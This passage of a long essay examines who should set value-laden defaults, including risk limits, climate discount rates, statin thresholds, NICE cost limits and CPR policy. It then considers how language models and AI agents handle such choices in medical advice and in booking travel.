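The case for letting experts decide how much risk to tolerate is stronger than it may seem, because public opinion can be inconsistent. Kelly reports that the risk allowed by the Environmental Protection Agency's arsenic limits varied a million-fold across regulations. She also reports that the agency's scientific advisers ranked hazardous waste near the bottom of the real dangers to the public, although it was near the top of the agency's priorities. Experts who applied a single standard might save more lives by moving money from feared but minor dangers to worse ones.

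Experts also understand small probabilities better than most people do, and they can act sooner. AI developers release new models every few months, whereas HSE's revised document came six years after Layfield's recommendation, following a first edition, a round of public comments and another inquiry.

HSE rejected the idea that ordinary people can't cope with such figures. It compared one in a million to the odds of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar. It wrote its document "in a spirit that final judgements" about tolerable risk belong to the people who bear the risk as well as to experts, and it left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the dangers. Knowing how reactors fail doesn't settle whether a village should bear a risk for the sake of a distant city. The demand for consistency is only partly convincing, because one standard for every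 hazard would ignore who consents and who benefits. Differences in consent and benefits might justify some of the gap between the arsenic limits, though hardly a factor of a million.

Speed matters less if the public decides in advance. A legislature could set the highest risk of mass death from AI that it will tolerate, and experts could test each new model against that limit without reopening the debate.

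The public may not respond when an agency consults it. The FDA specifically asked for comments on its one-in-a-million figure and, according to Kelly, received two. Researchers can instead survey people about the risks they would accept. Shrader-Frechette (2024), a philosopher at Notre Dame, writes that survey work by Finkel and Johnson supports treating risks below one in a million as negligible. If so, the FDA happened to choose well, since it had no such survey to go on.

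Even if the public sets the tolerable level of risk for frontier AI, experts may still decide a great deal. When HSE estimated the chance of a large release from a reactor, it thought that human errors and other factors it couldn't fully quantify would raise the figure by less than a factor of ten. Nobody can put a similar bound on estimates of the chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe. If the plausible estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 and the legislature tolerates 1 in 10,000, the experts decide whether to release the model by choosing which estimate to believe.

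## The discount rate in the economics of climate change

A limit on risk usually doesn't specify when the harm will happen. Carbon dioxide from a power station keeps warming the planet long after the station has closed, so many of the people who would suffer from the emissions aren't the ones who would pay to avoid them. Economists compare the later harm with the earlier cost by using a discount rate, the annual percentage rate at which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At a rate of 3 percent, £103 next year is worth £100 today.

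The choice of rate hardly matters over one year, but its effect compounds. At a discount rate of r, damage of D dollars in t years is worth D / (1 + r)^t today. Two well-known rates come from the economists Nicholas Stern, who produced the *Stern Review* for the British government in 2006, and William Nordhaus of Yale, his critic. *Discounting Disentangled*, a survey of economists by Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015, final version 2018), puts Stern's rate at 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's at 4.5 percent. The table shows what $100 of future damage is worth today at these rates and at 2 percent.

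| Discount rate | Damage in 50 years | Damage in 100 years | Damage in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $50 | $25 | $6.20 |
| 2% | $37 | $14 | $1.90 |
| 4.5% | $11 | $1.20 | 1.5 cents |

Stern would spend up to $25 today to prevent $100 of damage a century from now, about twenty times as much as Nordhaus would, so they could agree on every fact about the climate and still recommend very different policies.

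### What goes into the rate

Most of the debate uses a formula called the Ramsey rule, after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

In the rule, δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, which makes someone's well-being count for less merely because they live later. The term g is the growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much good. The rule therefore discounts future money both because it arrives later and because the people who receive it will probably be richer.

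The next table sets Stern's inputs beside one combination that gives 4.5 percent.

| Term | Where it comes from | *Stern Review* | A way to reach 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | Mostly chosen | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | Mostly chosen, though behaviour offers clues | 1 | 1.5 |
| g | Forecast | 1.3% | 2% |
| r | Calculated from the others, or observed in markets | 1.4% | 4.5% |

Stern thought it indefensible to give later generations less weight because of when they live. He set δ above zero only because humanity might become extinct, leaving nobody to suffer the damage. His δ of 0.1 percent implies about a 10 percent chance of extinction per century. Even the most openly ethical term in the formula therefore contains a factual estimate, which people who agree with Stern about fairness could still dispute.

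A high value of the other ethical term, η, expresses a strong dislike of inequality, so if future generations will be richer than we are, it is a reason to do less for them. With η at 2 instead of 1, Stern's rate would rise to 2.7 percent, and $100 of damage in a century would be worth $7 today instead of $25.

Economists usually call r the social discount rate, but Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, used that name for δ. When he wrote that Stern's social discount rate was near zero, he meant the 0.1 percent for δ, not the 1.4 percent for r. An AI system that summarised both sides without noticing this difference in terms would misreport the disagreement.

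### Reading the rate from the market

Nordhaus argued that Stern's call for deep, immediate emissions cuts would not hold under discounting assumptions "consistent with today's market place". Earlier economic models had mostly recommended modest cuts at first and steeper ones later.

One argument for market rates is that they let economists avoid choosing how much future people matter. When people save, borrow and invest, they reveal how they trade the present against the future, so an economist who uses those rates isn't imposing a personal morality. This argument resembles the one for keeping value questions away from experts.

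But the market doesn't reveal the two ethical terms separately. Nordhaus himself described r and g as observable and δ and η as normative, and pointed out that a modeler who wants to match the observed figures can't choose δ and η independently. Suppose the market return is 4.5 percent and growth is 2 percent. Each of the following pairs of δ and η fits those figures exactly, but they would give different discount rates if growth stopped.

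| η | δ | Rate if growth stopped | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years, without growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | $8 |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | $23 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | $61 |

Someone who cares little about future people can arrive at the same discount rate as someone who cares about them but expects them to be rich. If climate change makes the future poorer, it matters a great deal which of them is right.

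There is also more than one market rate. Drupp and colleagues cite estimates that, from 1900 to 2010, governments around the world paid an average of about 2 percent a year above inflation on bonds and about 1 percent on short-term bills. Riskier investments pay more. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but thought economists knew much less than they had assumed about which interest rate to use for climate change. How risky it is to invest in cutting emissions would be a technical question, though a hard one.

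Even if everyone agreed on the rate, it would mostly reflect saving decisions that concern people's own lives and families. Someone who borrows at 6 percent to buy a car hasn't expressed a view on what they owe to strangers in 2150, and those strangers can't take part in today's markets. People with more money also have more influence on market rates. *Discounting Nordhaus* argues, from a theory of growth in which the owners of capital do the saving, that a planner who takes preferences from market returns adopts the preferences of those owners. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (2007) accepts that comparisons with market returns are important but finds limits to their moral significance. Hume's gap applies here too, since a record of how people save doesn't establish how they ought to treat later generations.

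A better argument for looking at markets is that the money could be invested elsewhere. If other investments earn 4.5 percent a year, $25 invested today becomes about $2,000 in a century. Spending the $25 to prevent $100 of damage at that time would then be a poor way to help future people, however much we value them.

This argument only works if somebody invests the $25 and keeps the proceeds for the people whom climate change harms. Governments rarely do this, and if a government would otherwise spend the money on tax cuts, the right comparison is with tax cuts. Money also can't replace some losses, such as an extinct species or a drowned island. Whether a government would invest the money and how much the investment would earn are factual questions, but how much money would make up for the loss of an island is a value question.

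### The trouble with a rate near zero

Nordhaus's best objection to Stern is a hypothetical case in which scientists discover that a quirk of the climate will cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. Nordhaus calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15 percent of world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The sum is so large because Stern's method barely discounts future losses, so tiny ones add up over thousands of years.

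Nordhaus called this result absurd, and many people would agree, but nobody can establish that from market data. He was testing a principle against a judgement about a particular case, as philosophers often do in ethics. He also listed ethical views that Stern had passed over. One is that each generation should leave its successors at least as much capital as it inherited, counting nature and knowledge as well as machines. Another, from the philosopher John Rawls, is that society should do the most for the poorest generation, which would mean consuming more now if future people will be richer.

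A higher δ has awkward results too. At 1.5 percent a year, the well-being of someone living 100 years from now counts about 23 percent as much as ours, and that of someone living 500 years from now counts less than a thousandth as much. Few people who defend that rate would say that a child's suffering in 2500 hardly matters.

Using market rates is itself an ethical choice, because it lets today's savers set the terms for future people who can't take part in the market. That doesn't show that Stern's numbers are right. His ethical starting point is defensible, but it doesn't determine η, and his critics have good reasons to ask what else the money spent on cutting emissions could achieve.

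### Asking economists and philosophers

Drupp and colleagues surveyed 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals to find out how much experts disagree and why. In 2014, 197 of them answered. The 181 who recommended a long-term rate had a median recommendation of 2 percent and a mean of 2.27 percent. Their recommendations ranged from 0 to 10 percent, but 92 percent of respondents would have been comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent, and more than three-quarters accepted 2 percent.

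The economists agreed less about the components of the rate. Their most common value for δ was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the highest was 8 percent. Drupp and colleagues put each economist's answers for δ, η and g into the Ramsey rule, and the result matched the economist's recommended rate in only 36 cases. Many wanted to adjust for uncertainty, or for the growing scarcity of natural goods as people get richer.

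The survey also asked how much weight a government should give to justice towards future generations relative to expected financial returns. On average, the economists gave justice 62 percent of the weight, and 80 percent of them thought both were relevant. An economist who relied only on financial returns would typically recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice. Raising the rate from 1 to 3 percent, for example, lowers the present value of $100 of damage in a century from about $37 to about $5.

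Economists have no special training in ethics, so Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked philosophers the same questions for *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023). They found 46 who had written about discounting, and 29 replied. Only 11 named a rate. Their median was 2.4 percent and their mean was 2.27 percent, the same mean as the economists.

Philosophers and economists reached similar rates for different reasons. The median philosopher set δ at 0.075 percent, compared with the economists' 0.5 percent, and η at 1.25 instead of 1. With growth of 1.6 percent, the economists' median forecast, the philosophers' values give a rate of 2.08 percent and the economists' give 2.1 percent. The philosophers were more impartial about time, which lowers the rate, and more averse to inequality, which raises it by almost as much because future people are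 expected to be richer.

Nesje and colleagues then put both sets of values into Nordhaus's climate model, which others had updated. The philosophers' values gave a cost of $219 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, and the economists' gave $227. Both sets of values implied cutting emissions fast enough to hold warming to about 1.4°C by the end of the century.

This agreement is less solid than it looks. No philosopher held the median pair of values, which combines one person's δ with another's η. When the researchers ran the model separately for each expert and took the median of the results, the price of carbon fell by roughly half, to $112 for philosophers and $130 for economists, and warming reached 1.8°C. Almost half of the philosophers gave no numbers, and several objected that the framework behind the discount rate can't capture every idea of fairness.

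One way to handle the disagreement is to average the two positions. Suppose an official thinks Stern's 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's 4.5 percent are equally likely to be right. Averaging the rates gives 2.95 percent, which makes $100 of damage in a century worth about $5.50 today. Averaging the present values under each rate, $25 and $1.20, gives about $13, which corresponds to a rate of only about 2.1 percent. Distant damage is worth almost nothing today at the higher rate, so the average present value depends mostly on the lower rate, and the effective rate falls as the damage gets further away.

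The effect can be very large. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) starts from an uncertain rate with an average above 7 percent. Treating that average as fixed gives a cost of $9.80 per tonne of carbon, while letting the effective rate decline over time gives $145. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so these figures correspond to roughly $2.70 and $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide.)

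Averaging makes sense when the uncertainty is about future interest rates, because that is ordinary forecasting. It is harder to justify when people disagree about what we owe to later generations. Giving Stern and Nordhaus equal weight is a compromise between moral views, and someone has to decide that the weights should be equal.

### The price of a tonne

The discount rate affects policy mainly through the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American officials have used it to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. A rule that costs $100 for each tonne it avoids passes if the social cost of carbon is $190 but, unless it has other benefits, fails if it is $51.

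Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) describes how the American figure changed between administrations. President Trump's first administration used between $1 and $7 a tonne, with discount rates between 3 and 7 percent. It also counted only harm within the United States, a decision about whose losses matter. In 2021 the Biden administration went back to $51, using a 3 percent rate and counting damage worldwide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the figure to $190 in 2023, with a rate that starts at 2 percent.

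EPA also published the results for other rates. For a tonne emitted in 2020, Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $120 at 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent, so lowering the rate by one percentage point almost triples the cost. EPA had also improved its models of the climate and of the damage from warming, so discounting explains only part of the rise from $51 to $190. Extrapolating from EPA's figures suggests that its new models would have given roughly $80 at the old 3 percent rate. If that is right, the lower rate contributed more to the increase than the improved models did.

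EPA justified its choice of a 2 percent discount rate partly by the fall in long-term returns on government bonds, according to *The role of Enhanced Geothermal Systems in the energy transition at Cornell* (2024), a workshop report that covers the history of the social cost of carbon. EPA therefore reached the rate most experts find acceptable by relying on market data alone, an approach that Nesje and colleagues found few economists or philosophers support. The bond argument may be easier to defend in court, but it makes the value placed on future lives depend on the bond market. If real returns rose to 4 percent, the same reasoning would sharply reduce the estimate, even though neither the climate nor the people it affects had changed.

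In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the government's working group on the social cost of greenhouse gases, withdrew its estimates and told the EPA to consider dropping the figure from federal decisions. Leaving the figure out of a cost-benefit analysis has the same effect as setting it to zero, unless officials give some weight to damage they haven't priced.

### What rate does a language model assume?

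When someone asks an AI system what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society, the answer depends on a discount rate. No published experiment seems to have tested which rate language models assume. A model probably repeats a published estimate, and $7, $51 and $190 have all been official US figures within the past decade.

*EconEvals* (2025) tested how patient models are with money. Models chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum later, and the researchers calculated the interest rate that best fitted the choices. They also told models which rate the user wanted and checked whether the choices matched it. This would be a useful test for climate questions too, because people can't decide the discount rate in a model's analysis if the model can't apply the rate they give it.

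The results of such tests vary widely. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that the choices of OpenAI's GPT models implied yearly discount rates of roughly 170 to 220 percent, so that $100 in a year was worth about $33 now. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Claude and Google's Gemini answered a standard 27-question survey about money. Their answers implied that $100 in a year was worth about $63 now, compared with $17 for people who took the survey in an earlier study. The two experiments used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

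Neither result is much evidence about climate costs. At EPA's rate, $100 a year from now is worth about $98 today. Impatience about one's own money, whether a saver's or a model's, is also a poor guide to what we owe future generations.

In three or four sentences, a good answer about the cost of carbon would give the figure, the discount rate, the year of the emissions, and whether the estimate covers worldwide damage. It would also give the figure at a higher and a lower rate, and explain that the rate depends partly on how much weight people give to later generations. If the user wants a single figure, the system can reasonably use a 2 percent rate because it has the widest support in both surveys, as long as it says that this rate is a default.

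The system can often avoid the question of values. Suppose a city council asks whether to buy electric buses that will cut emissions around 2030. EPA's estimates of the social cost of carbon for that year are $140 a tonne at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, $230 at 2 percent and $380 at 1.5 percent. If the buses cost $60 for each tonne they avoid, the system can say they are worth buying at all three rates. If they cost $180, they are worth buying at 2 percent but not at 2.5 percent, so the council has to choose the rate.

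Few councillors have an opinion about η, so the system could ask them whether harm to someone born in 2100 should count as much as harm to someone alive today, and how much more an extra dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one. It could then work out the discount rate from their answers. Like many of the philosophers, the councillors may find it hard to answer these questions with a number. One economist who replied to Drupp and colleagues preferred to show policymakers the possible paths of consumption, temperature and income distribution and let them choose, rather than calculate a best policy.

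## Statin thresholds and other medical defaults

City councils rarely have to choose a discount rate, but doctors weigh a burden now against a possible harm later many times a day. Few of their patients could put a number on how much a future heart attack matters to them, so medical guidelines set defaults, which apply unless someone decides otherwise. Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The default for prescribing them depends largely on the patient's estimated risk over the next ten years, which a doctor gets by entering age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details into a calculator. If the risk is above a threshold, the doctor offers or recommends a statin.

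### The American and British thresholds

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 American guideline in March. Doctors used to recommend a statin at a ten-year risk of 7.5 percent. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, they now recommend one at 5 percent and consider it reasonable between 3 and 5 percent after a discussion with the patient. A statin is also reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3 percent, for example if their thirty-year risk is at least 10 percent.

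The risk calculator changed along with the threshold, so the lower threshold doesn't necessarily mean that more people qualify. The new calculator, PREVENT, gives estimates about 40 to 50 percent lower than its predecessor's. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, used national survey data to separate the effects of the two changes. Switching calculators while keeping the 7.5 percent threshold would have cut the number of adults who take a statin or qualify for a firm recommendation by 10.4 million. Lowering the threshold to 5 percent restored 7.4 million, for a net drop of 3 million. With the weaker recommendations included, the total rose by 20.8 million, to 59 percent of adults aged 30 to 79, mainly because of the thirty-year rule. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded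 Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) gives a similar estimate of nearly 25 million.

Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* gives two reasons for starting statins at a ten-year risk of 3 percent. In trials, statins did more good than harm in groups where at least 3 percent of people had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. A 3 percent threshold on the new calculator also covers about as many adults as 5 percent did on the old one. The second reason depends on the judgement that the old guideline covered roughly the right number of people.

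Designing the calculator also involved a choice about fairness, because accuracy alone doesn't settle whether it should use a patient's race. The old calculator used race and the new one doesn't. Diao and colleagues estimate that the share of Black adults who take a statin or qualify for a firm recommendation to take one fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for all adults, although Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than white Americans.

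The main British guideline is *Cardiovascular disease*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. It recommends offering a statin at a ten-year risk of 10 percent, as calculated by QRISK3. Since May 2023 it has also advised against ruling out a statin below 10 percent if the patient has an informed preference for one or the score may be too low. QRISK3 counts angina and minor strokes, which PREVENT doesn't, so it tends to give the same person a higher figure. This makes the gap between the two countries' thresholds, 10 percent and 5 percent, smaller than it looks.

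### How many people should take a statin to prevent one heart attack?

Suppose statins cut the risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter. Of 100 people with a ten-year risk of 10 percent, 10 would have one without the drug and 7.5 with it. Treating all 100 prevents 2.5 events, or one for every 40 people. In general, the number of people who need treatment to prevent one event is 1 / (risk × 0.25).

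| Ten-year risk | Events prevented per 1,000 people treated | People treated for ten years to prevent one event |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 40 |
| 7.5% | 19 | 53 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 80 |
| 3% | 7.5 | 133 |

Better evidence could change this table. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported a NICE estimate that statins would spare about 20 of every 1,000 people with a 5 percent risk. That is one in 50 rather than one in 80, and implies that the drugs cut risk by 40 percent. Which figure is right is a technical question, and the difference is large enough to move many people across a threshold.

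However good the trials are, they can't establish how many people it is worth treating with a daily tablet for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke, but any threshold implies an answer. If statins cut risk by a quarter, a panel that sets the threshold at 10 percent judges that treating 40 people to prevent one heart attack or stroke is worthwhile and treating 53 isn't. The reasoning is the same as in the formula for how much evidence of a dioxin risk to require, with the burden of treatment in place of a false alarm.

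EBSCO, a medical information company, reports that the lower American thresholds rest mainly on a meta-analysis, which pools earlier trials, and that benefit exceeded harm at a risk of around 3 percent. That finding depends on a value judgment as well as measurement, because comparing muscle pain with heart attacks requires deciding how many cases of one equal the other.

NICE has doctors tell patients that the risk of muscle pain is small and that severe muscle damage is extremely rare. For most people, the burden of a statin is largely the daily tablet, the blood tests and perhaps the feeling of having become a patient. Some people mind this much more than others. A patient with a 7 percent risk has about a 1 in 57 chance that ten years of tablets will prevent a heart attack or stroke. Someone who would take the tablets for a 1 in 100 chance should accept, and someone who would want at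 least a 1 in 30 chance should decline.

Under the thirty-year rule, people in their thirties and forties would start taking tablets for a benefit that may come when they are 65. Patient Care (2026) reports another estimate, that the new guideline makes 21 million more adults eligible, most of them with a ten-year risk below 3 percent. For them, the case for treatment depends heavily on how much they care about a heart attack decades away.

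### How panels record the judgement

Many guideline panels use a method called GRADE to turn evidence into recommendations. The panel fills in an evidence-to-decision table, which covers how large the benefits and harms are, how certain the evidence is, how much patients care about each outcome and how much patients differ in this. It also covers cost, fairness and whether the treatment is practical. The panel then makes a strong recommendation if almost all well-informed patients would want the treatment, so doctors can make it the usual course. It makes a conditional one if most would want it but many wouldn't, so the doctor should help each patient decide.

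A panel can be completely certain what a drug does and still make only a conditional recommendation, because patients disagree about whether the effect is worth having. This is close to a written rule for when to hand a decision back to the patient. The American and British statin guidelines make a similar distinction in their own wording. American doctors "recommend" a statin at 5 percent cardiovascular risk and find it "reasonable" at 3 percent, while British doctors "offer" one at 10 percent and don't rule it out below that. Pulse reported that the draft British guideline had asked doctors to "consider" a statin for people below 10 percent who wanted one, which is a little stronger than the final version.

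GRADE depends on the panel being right about what informed patients would choose, and panel members may be more willing to take tablets than their patients are. As a safeguard, NICE requires doctors to discuss risks and benefits before anyone starts a statin, take the patient's preferences into account, and record a refusal, so nobody has to take a tablet because of a threshold. But the threshold largely determines who has that discussion. A patient with a 9 percent risk may never hear that a statin is an option, because nothing prompts the doctor to mention it.

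### What a health service will pay

When taxpayers fund treatment, someone also has to decide how much a health benefit is worth in money. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state judged half as good counts as half. If a new drug costs £6,600 more per patient than the current treatment and adds 0.2 QALYs on average, each extra QALY costs £33,000.

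For about twenty years, NICE's standard limit was between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY, so this drug would normally have been too expensive. According to *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs*, a new range of £25,000 to £35,000 took effect on 1 April 2026, and committees have some discretion within and beyond it. The drug now falls inside the range, although the evidence about it has not changed. NICE expects the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70.

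The government chose the new range. NICE welcomes this division of labour because it thinks elected politicians should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. The arrangement resembles the proposal for AI, since officials do the calculations and people who answer to voters set the weight. But Baroness Merron (2026), a health minister, explained in the parliamentary answer *Prescription Drugs* that the government had agreed to the increase as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. The weight didn't come from a public debate about the value of health. Unless the health budget grows to match, the extra money for new medicines will come out of other patients' care.

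For now, the new range covers only NICE's appraisals of individual medicines and technologies, not guidelines such as the one on statins. Medicines for extremely rare diseases have a separate limit of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. NICE attributes the higher limit to the difficulty of developing drugs for very few patients, and does not claim that those patients' lives are worth more.

### Resuscitation

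A person who does nothing about statins gets no treatment, but if a hospital patient's heart stops, staff generally start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) unless the patient has refused it or a doctor has already decided against it. Staff have no time to ask, and the patient couldn't answer.

This default favours the mistake that is easier to correct, because a patient who survives against their wishes may be able to refuse later treatment, while a death can't be undone. The argument is weaker for someone already close to death, because CPR can break ribs, often fails, and may leave a survivor with brain damage and unable to refuse anything. Doctors therefore encourage seriously ill people to record their wishes beforehand (advance care planning). Many never do, and the decision falls to relatives. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in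 which people deciding for a patient misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of cases.

### From Watson to language models

In the 2010s IBM sold Watson for Oncology, which suggested and ranked treatments for cancer patients. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in *Computer knows best?* (2019) that fixed and hidden value judgements in such systems could undermine shared decision-making between doctor and patient. Ranking chemotherapy above a gentler treatment, for example, requires a judgement about how many extra months of life justify how much sickness. McDougall wanted systems to be "value-flexible", so that the ranking would respond to each patient's goals.

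IBM responded in The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology* that Watson supplied information and left decisions to doctors. That protects the doctor's freedom more than the patient's, because a doctor who sees a ranked list without the weights behind it can't easily tell a patient why one option came first.

Watson is no longer in use, but researchers have started to measure the same problem in language models. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, with AI help and physician review, that each offer two defensible options. One is whether to send a psychiatric patient home or keep them in hospital against their will. The researchers labelled whether each option promotes or violates four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding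 harm, and justice. They gave every case to 12 models, ten times each, and to 25 American physicians once.

The researchers worked out how much weight each model gave to each principle from its choices. If a model keeps choosing to avoid harm even when that overrides the patient, avoiding harm gets a large weight and autonomy a small one. Eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6 and 13 percent of the total weight, compared with 44 percent for the physicians as a group.

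These percentages are less reliable than the comparison between models. When other physicians relabelled the cases, three of those four models were still the furthest from the physicians, but the top-ranked principle changed for half of the 12 models. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. OpenAI partly funded the research, though its own model was among the outliers.

A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases, while in almost half of the cases no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. A single doctor asked ten times might be just as consistent, so this doesn't show that models are more rigid than doctors. But patients can get a second opinion from another doctor, while everyone who consults the same model gets the same leaning.

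When the researchers also removed the instruction to choose, about 99 percent of answers still recommended one option. The models usually mentioned the principles on both sides first, so a reader could easily mistake the recommendation for a balanced summary. A system that followed the proposal to leave value questions to people would have recommended an option less often, although the prompt did ask for an experienced physician's advice, and physicians do make recommendations.

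Telling a model what a patient wants may change its recommendation less than the patient would expect. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models on a cancer case and a heart case, with and without statements of the patient's values, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, the averages ran from 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro to 3.5 for GPT-5.2. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, and not always in the direction the patient wanted. This is limited evidence, since the study used only two cases and the models rated their own recommendations. Some treatments should also stay the same whatever the patient prefers. Still, a patient who reads "given your wish to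 avoid side effects" might reasonably assume that the wish had affected the recommendation.

Much of the disagreement between models may come from weaker ones. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models 60 short yes-or-no questions in medical ethics, and pairs of models agreed 79 percent of the time. The small Llama-3-8B approved the proposed action in 17 percent of its answers, while the other four did so in 39 to 44 percent. The researchers didn't define correct answers, so their results show how the models lean but not which is right. Developers have released newer models since all three studies.

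One proposed remedy is a label, similar to a nutrition label, that would tell hospitals which way a system's recommendations lean. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* illustrates the idea with a back pain case in which a system set up for a hospital that earns money from scans recommends a scan, while an insurer's system recommends waiting. A label would help a hospital avoid buying the wrong system, but it would do less for a patient whose priorities differ from the label's. It would also have to cover each field of medicine separately, because in Basu's test GPT-5.2 was one point more aggressive about the heart case than about the cancer case.

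### An AI that speaks for an unconscious patient

Sim and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could learn a person's wishes well enough to represent them. In workshops, 15 people aged 40 or over told an agent built on GPT-4o what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided whether they would want CPR. After deciding, they saw the agent's recommendation and reasons.

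The participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 87 percent. In nine of those 65, however, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then sided with the agent. The agent matched people's original choices in 56 cases, or 75 percent. Relatives may match them less often, but the figure for relatives comes from other research and isn't directly comparable.

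In those nine cases, the agent may have helped people work out what they wanted, or it may have talked them out of it with a fluent explanation. Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one stated preference as they went through the scenarios, which suggests that some were still forming their preferences. This is a good reason to hold such conversations while people are well, and a reason to be careful about letting an agent act alone later, when the patient can't object. Some participants wanted a human to sign off on the agent's decisions.

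### When to ask the patient

A patient who arrives at hospital with a serious infection needs dozens of decisions made within hours, about antibiotics, fluids, scans and monitoring. They may be feverish and frightened, and their answers then may not reflect what they would want a week later. When asked to choose, many people ask what the doctor would do, so following a default can itself be what the patient wants.

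Asking patients also takes time. If each of the 20.8 million Americans newly eligible for a statin discussed it with a doctor for 15 minutes, doctors would spend about 5 million hours on these discussions. An AI system could explain the options using far less of doctors' time, and as often as the patient liked, but it can't give a sick person more energy to decide.

Defaults are easiest to defend when most informed patients would choose them, when patients know they can refuse, and when a mistake is easy to undo. The statin default is fairly easy to defend, since anyone can stop taking the tablets. A default against CPR for everyone over a certain age would be very hard to defend, because people of that age disagree about whether they want CPR and a mistake would be irreversible.

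The wide variation between patients is a reason to ask about a few things that affect many decisions, such as how much discomfort a patient would accept for a longer life, and to leave the choice of antibiotic to the doctor. For statins, an AI system could ask more only when the answer might change the advice. At a 30 percent risk, the chance of benefit over ten years is about 1 in 13, and most people could hear the standard recommendation and accept or refuse it. At 6 percent, the chance is about 1 in 67, and the system could ask whether that seems worth a daily tablet. If the patient would rather have a recommendation, the system could give the one in their country's guideline and mention that other countries use different thresholds.

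## Choices AI agents make when the instructions are silent

Medical guidelines give doctors a default for patients who state no preference, but nobody has written such defaults for ordinary errands. Suppose a researcher in London tells an AI agent, "book me a trip to the conference". The agent can search websites, fill in forms and pay with her card. Her calendar shows that the conference is in Amsterdam and starts at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday. The agent finds three ways to get there (the figures are invented).

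| Option | Cost, including hotel | Journey each way | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight early on Tuesday | £320 | 5 hours, leaving home at 2.30 a.m. | 120 kg |
| Flight on Monday evening | £450 | 5 hours | 120 kg |
| Train on Monday afternoon | £480 | 6 hours | 15 kg |

She didn't say whether a night's sleep is worth £130, or whether emitting 105 kilograms less carbon dioxide is worth another £30 and a longer journey. She also didn't say whether to take the £15 discount that the hotel's website offers customers who let it share their details with advertisers. But the agent can't book anything without weighing price, time, comfort, emissions and privacy.

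A task is underspecified when the instructions and available context don't determine what the agent should do. Context often narrows the choice. If a traveler has a meeting in London until six on Monday, her booking agent can rule out the afternoon train. If she has taken the train to every conference for three years, the agent has a good reason to book one again. When context doesn't settle the choice, the agent has to ask her or choose for her. AI data analysts face the same choice about statistical methods, but a booking agent also spends someone's money.

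The proposal to leave value questions to people seems to favour having an agent ask the traveller when her instructions are silent. But the agent could also ask about the seat, the breakfast, the insurance and the walk from the hotel, and she had it book the trip so that she wouldn't have to think about such things.

### Thirty everyday tasks

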